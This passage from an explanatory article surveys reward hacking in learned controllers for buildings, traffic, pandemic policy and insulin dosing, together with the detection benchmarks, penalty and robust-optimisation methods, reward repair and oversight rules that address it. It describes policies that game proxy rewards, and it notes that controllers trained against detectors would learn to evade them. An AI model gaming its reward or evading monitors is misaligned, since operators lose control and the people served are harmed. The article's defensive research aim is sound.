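In shadow mode, where the new controller only makes recommendations, operators can review its largest disagreements with the existing one. They can't observe the effects of those recommendations, because the existing controller still runs the system. If the new controller would let a building cool to 14 °C overnight but the existing one holds it at 18 °C, the log will contain repeated recommendations to heat less but not the low temperatures that would have resulted.

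After shadow mode, the new controller can take over a few zones in mild weather, with the existing controller as a fallback. Operators should test the switch to the fallback before they rely on it, for example by feeding the software an impossible sensor reading. Alternating days between the two controllers, as in the live cooling plants, gives a fair measure of savings. A controller that plans with a learned model also needs the sensitivity tests that the team ran at those plants.

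Operators should also record when the fallback takes over. If it runs the plant only 5 percent of the time, but during the hottest hours of the year, the savings from the other 95 percent are weak evidence about summer peaks.

### Can software flag a bad policy?

These tests take a lot of human attention, so software that could pick out suspicious controllers would help. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test this. They trained 74 policies of different sizes on five of their traffic and COVID-19 tasks. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and ambiguous cases were left out.

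The detectors compared the unknown policy with a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and found acceptable but not optimal. They never saw the true reward. At regular intervals during a run, a detector measured how far apart the two policies' action probabilities were in the same situation. It used one of two standard distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities are identical. The unknown policy's final score was either the average distance over the run or the range of distances.

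Pan and colleagues measured the detectors by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent on average. The COVID-19 task had 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, so there were 42 pairs with one of each. The best detector ranked 37 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 88.1 percent.

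| Task | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of travel time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
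| COVID-19, political cost omitted | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The two that use averages did little better than guessing on the most striking failure, in which cars stop on the ramp to keep the highway moving. The one that uses the range did better on that failure but poorly on another merging task. Someone with a new plant couldn't know which detector to trust.

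The samples are also small. The first task has only three acceptable policies and 21 pairs to compare, so reversing one pair changes the AUROC by nearly 5 percentage points.

The study also reports an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies that the detector catches. This score overstates how well the detectors work. All three reached 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because seven of the ten policies were problematic. Pan and colleagues also chose each detector's alarm threshold after seeing the labels, which an operator with one unlabelled controller can't do.

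The results are probably weak partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better. Small differences in actions can also add up to a very different outcome. A distance score is still a quick way to choose which days to inspect by hand. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors in training too, but warn that the controller would then learn to evade them, so the detectors would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

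### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw and colleagues also start from a trusted policy, but use it to define reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy leads to a lower true reward than the trusted policy earns.

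The definition avoids the problem with Skalse and colleagues' stricter one, under which almost every useful proxy is hackable. It also fits Shieh and Fu's frozen office. The rule-based controllers kept empty zones at around 12 °C or above, so their records would not have shown that the score ignored freezing. The optimised controller took the building into conditions those records did not cover. But the definition depends heavily on the trusted policy. If the existing controller is poor, a new one can fall far short of what people want and still not count as hacking.

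Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true improvement. If P is the proxy's improvement over the trusted policy and T is the true improvement, both measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the trusted one:

χ² = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

Here μ is the share of time the new policy spends in each combination of situation and action, and μ₀ is the same share for the trusted policy. Both shares are discounted, so later steps count for less.

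Suppose a building is cold 1 percent of the time under the trusted policy and 10 percent under the new one. If we look only at whether it is warm or cold, χ² is 0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01 − 1, or about 0.82. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If the new policy leaves the building cold half the time, χ² rises to about 24 and the proxy has to improve by almost 3 standard deviations. The formula gives no guarantee for conditions that the trusted policy never produces.

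Following the formula, the software subtracts a penalty that grows with √χ² during training. It can't calculate χ² directly in a complex task, so it trains a second neural network, a *discriminator*, to tell which policy a situation came from. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of μ/μ₀. Training alternates between updating this network and improving the controller.

The penalty covers differences from the trusted policy in the situations reached as well as in the actions taken. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions alone gave little or no improvement over the trusted policy in the insulin and pandemic tasks, even at the best penalty strength.

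### Training against the worst plausible reward

With a penalty on departures, the controller still optimises the proxy as if it were the right objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and trains the controller to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards it scores lowest.

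Any such reward, once scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, consists of r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the unknown part is lowest wherever the new controller spends more time than the trusted one. This gives a formula for the worst result:

worst case = rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

If r is 0.8, P is 1 and χ² is 2, the worst case is an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.19 for the same values. Although these guarantees are close, the training objectives weight the proxy and the penalty differently.

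Liu and colleagues also made a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known terms, so the worst case is a set of weights that engineers can read. In a building, a high worst-case weight on compressor starts would mean that the controller's result depends on starts not mattering much, so someone should check the starts.

The earlier implementation also trained the discriminator too little, so the controller still entered situations the trusted policy never produced. In the traffic task, these situations made up about 0.04 percent of the discounted time. More discriminator training roughly halved that share, and the robust method brought it to zero in the sampled runs.

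### Results on traffic, pandemic and insulin

Both teams tested their methods on three tasks based on Pan and colleagues' work. The table gives the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better. The trusted policies score differently in the two studies, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and controller | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laidlaw: trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
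| Laidlaw: proxy with no correction | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Laidlaw: best penalty on situations | −1,150 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Laidlaw: trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Liu: trusted policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Liu: Laidlaw's method | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Liu: Laidlaw's method, discriminator trained longer | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Liu: robust method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
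| Liu: robust method for weighted sums | −675 | −9.90 | not tested |

The corrections prevented the worst failures. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task, the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy reward did far worse than the trusted policy, while the best penalty halved the trusted policy's loss. The pandemic result came from a different distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² in rare situations. The best version with χ² scored −10.68.

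Neither method is clearly better on the true reward. The original penalty did better than the general robust method in the traffic task and slightly worse in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, it did worse than the trusted policy.

The robust method's main advantage is in the worst case. On a scale where the trusted policy scores 0, the robust method's worst-case score in traffic was −268, compared with about −19,600 for the original penalty. In the insulin task, the scores were −1.7 and −27.5. The robust method's scores are still negative, so its controllers could be worse than the trusted policy under some reward that fits the data.

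The version for weighted sums did have positive worst-case scores, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, when the true reward used only the proxy's terms. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores with the true reward's terms, including travel time and political cost, they fell to −0.12 and −0.17. People would most want the guarantee when the proxy omits a goal or measures one wrongly, but it did not hold in those cases.

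Both methods also need someone to choose a strength. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but nobody can choose it that way when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of the three tasks, and the robust controller did worse than the trusted policy in 19 of the 27 cases.

They then picked the correlation with the best worst-case score, a choice that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The chosen values were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and all three controllers beat the trusted policy. The results are encouraging, but three simulated tasks are weak evidence that the rule would work in a real plant. An engineer could instead estimate the correlation by having people score a sample of logged situations.

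Another approach reduces the reward wherever it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this when several value estimates disagree or when annotators give different ratings. The method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators. It assumes that errors are larger where there is more disagreement. That assumption fails if everyone overlooks the same thing, for example if a comfort score rates an empty office the same whether it is frozen or warm.

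### What a trusted policy costs in lost improvement

Staying close to a trusted policy also means giving up improvements it never tried. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, training on the true reward gave a rough measure of the possible improvement. The best penalties achieved 84 percent of that improvement in the traffic task, 86 percent in the insulin task and only 21 percent in the pandemic task. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength.

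The pandemic figure is probably low because the best policy is far from the trusted one. Every correction of this kind has the same difficulty, since the controller can't learn from the penalty whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous or better. More caution can also directly lower the result. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer, the controller spent less time in unfamiliar situations, but its traffic score fell from −666 to −799.

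The existing controller in the Brussels house did not heat in advance, so a strong penalty for departing from its usual temperatures would discourage early heating and leave some mornings cold. An MPC controller that people have already checked, or a mixture of several acceptable controllers, would be a better trusted policy. The designer could also relax the penalty in small steps and repeat the held-out tests after each step.

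### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the trusted policy only for comparison, so the controller remains free to move away from it. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy + correction

The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a controller on the current reward.
2. Record runs by this controller and by the trusted policy.
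3. Ask someone which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit all the answers so far.

Suppose the proxy gives −10 to a weekend on which an empty office freezes and −14 to one with frost protection, but a person prefers the second. The software could fix the ranking by raising the reward for frost protection or by lowering the reward for freezing, and the usual way of learning from comparisons allows either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms that favour small corrections. One applies to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and the other applies to the preferred run in the remaining pairs. The software therefore mostly lowers the reward for the bad behaviour. Both terms fade over time in case the proxy has other kinds of error.

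This choice affects what the controller tries next. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the usual method raised the reward for whatever the trusted policy did, so the robot copied that policy and ignored the other plants. Lowering the reward for the bad behaviour instead left the robot with a reason to try the other plants, and it went on to do so.

The repaired rewards produced controllers that beat the trusted policy in all four tasks. They also did better than the method that optimises the proxy while penalising departures from the trusted policy. Policies retrained from scratch on the repaired traffic, pandemic and insulin rewards came close to those trained on the true reward. For the pandemic task, this is much better than the 21 percent that Laidlaw and colleagues achieved. The study plots these results on a scale from 0 for the trusted policy to 1 for training on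 the true reward, so an exact comparison with the table isn't possible.

Repair also worked about as well when the trusted policy was a randomly initialised network. That policy mainly provides a useful contrast, so it doesn't have to be good. But the proxy has to contain some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward in the grid world, the method did not recover good behaviour. In traffic, repair was not significantly better than every alternative, and learning a reward from scratch did about as well early on.

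The biggest uncertainty is whether people could provide the comparisons. In these experiments, software generated every answer from the true reward, with some random errors. One insulin run lasts 5,760 five-minute steps, so each of the many comparisons would require a doctor to review two 20-day records of blood sugar and insulin doses. Doubling the noise in the answers worsened the results in the grid world. A person who doesn't think to check for frozen pipes would give consistently wrong answers, which are harder to correct than random noise.

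Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the controller stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the trusted policy, assuming perfectly consistent answers about every possible pair of runs. A better policy may still exist, but if the controller already beats the trusted policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, comparing them further may not lead to any correction.

In a building, it may be most practical for an operator to compare a dozen unusual days from the new controller with ordinary days from the old one, and use the comparisons to add a missing term to the reward by hand. After any correction, the controller has to go through all the tests again, because a repaired reward can still fail. In the insulin example, one that worked at one length of training failed at a longer one.

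### Records and official duties

Repeated corrections are hard to follow unless someone writes them down. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a format for this. A reward report describes what the system optimises and why, who is affected, how engineers built and evaluated it, and when they will review it. The operators update the report as the system and its surroundings change. For a building, useful entries would include each weight with its unit, the measures kept out of the reward, each time the fallback intervened, and the reason for every change. A report can't prevent a bad reward, but the next engineer can use it to find out why a limit exists before removing it.

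The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, may also apply to some controllers. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must monitor their operation, assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A controller that protects a district heating network could be high-risk, but an office controller that only saves energy often will not be.

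The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australian and other partner agencies. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The non-binding guidance recommends that operators understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes in place. For a learned plant controller, that means much the same precautions as the field trials used: tests before the controller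 takes over, continuous monitoring, and a conventional controller that operators can switch to at any time.
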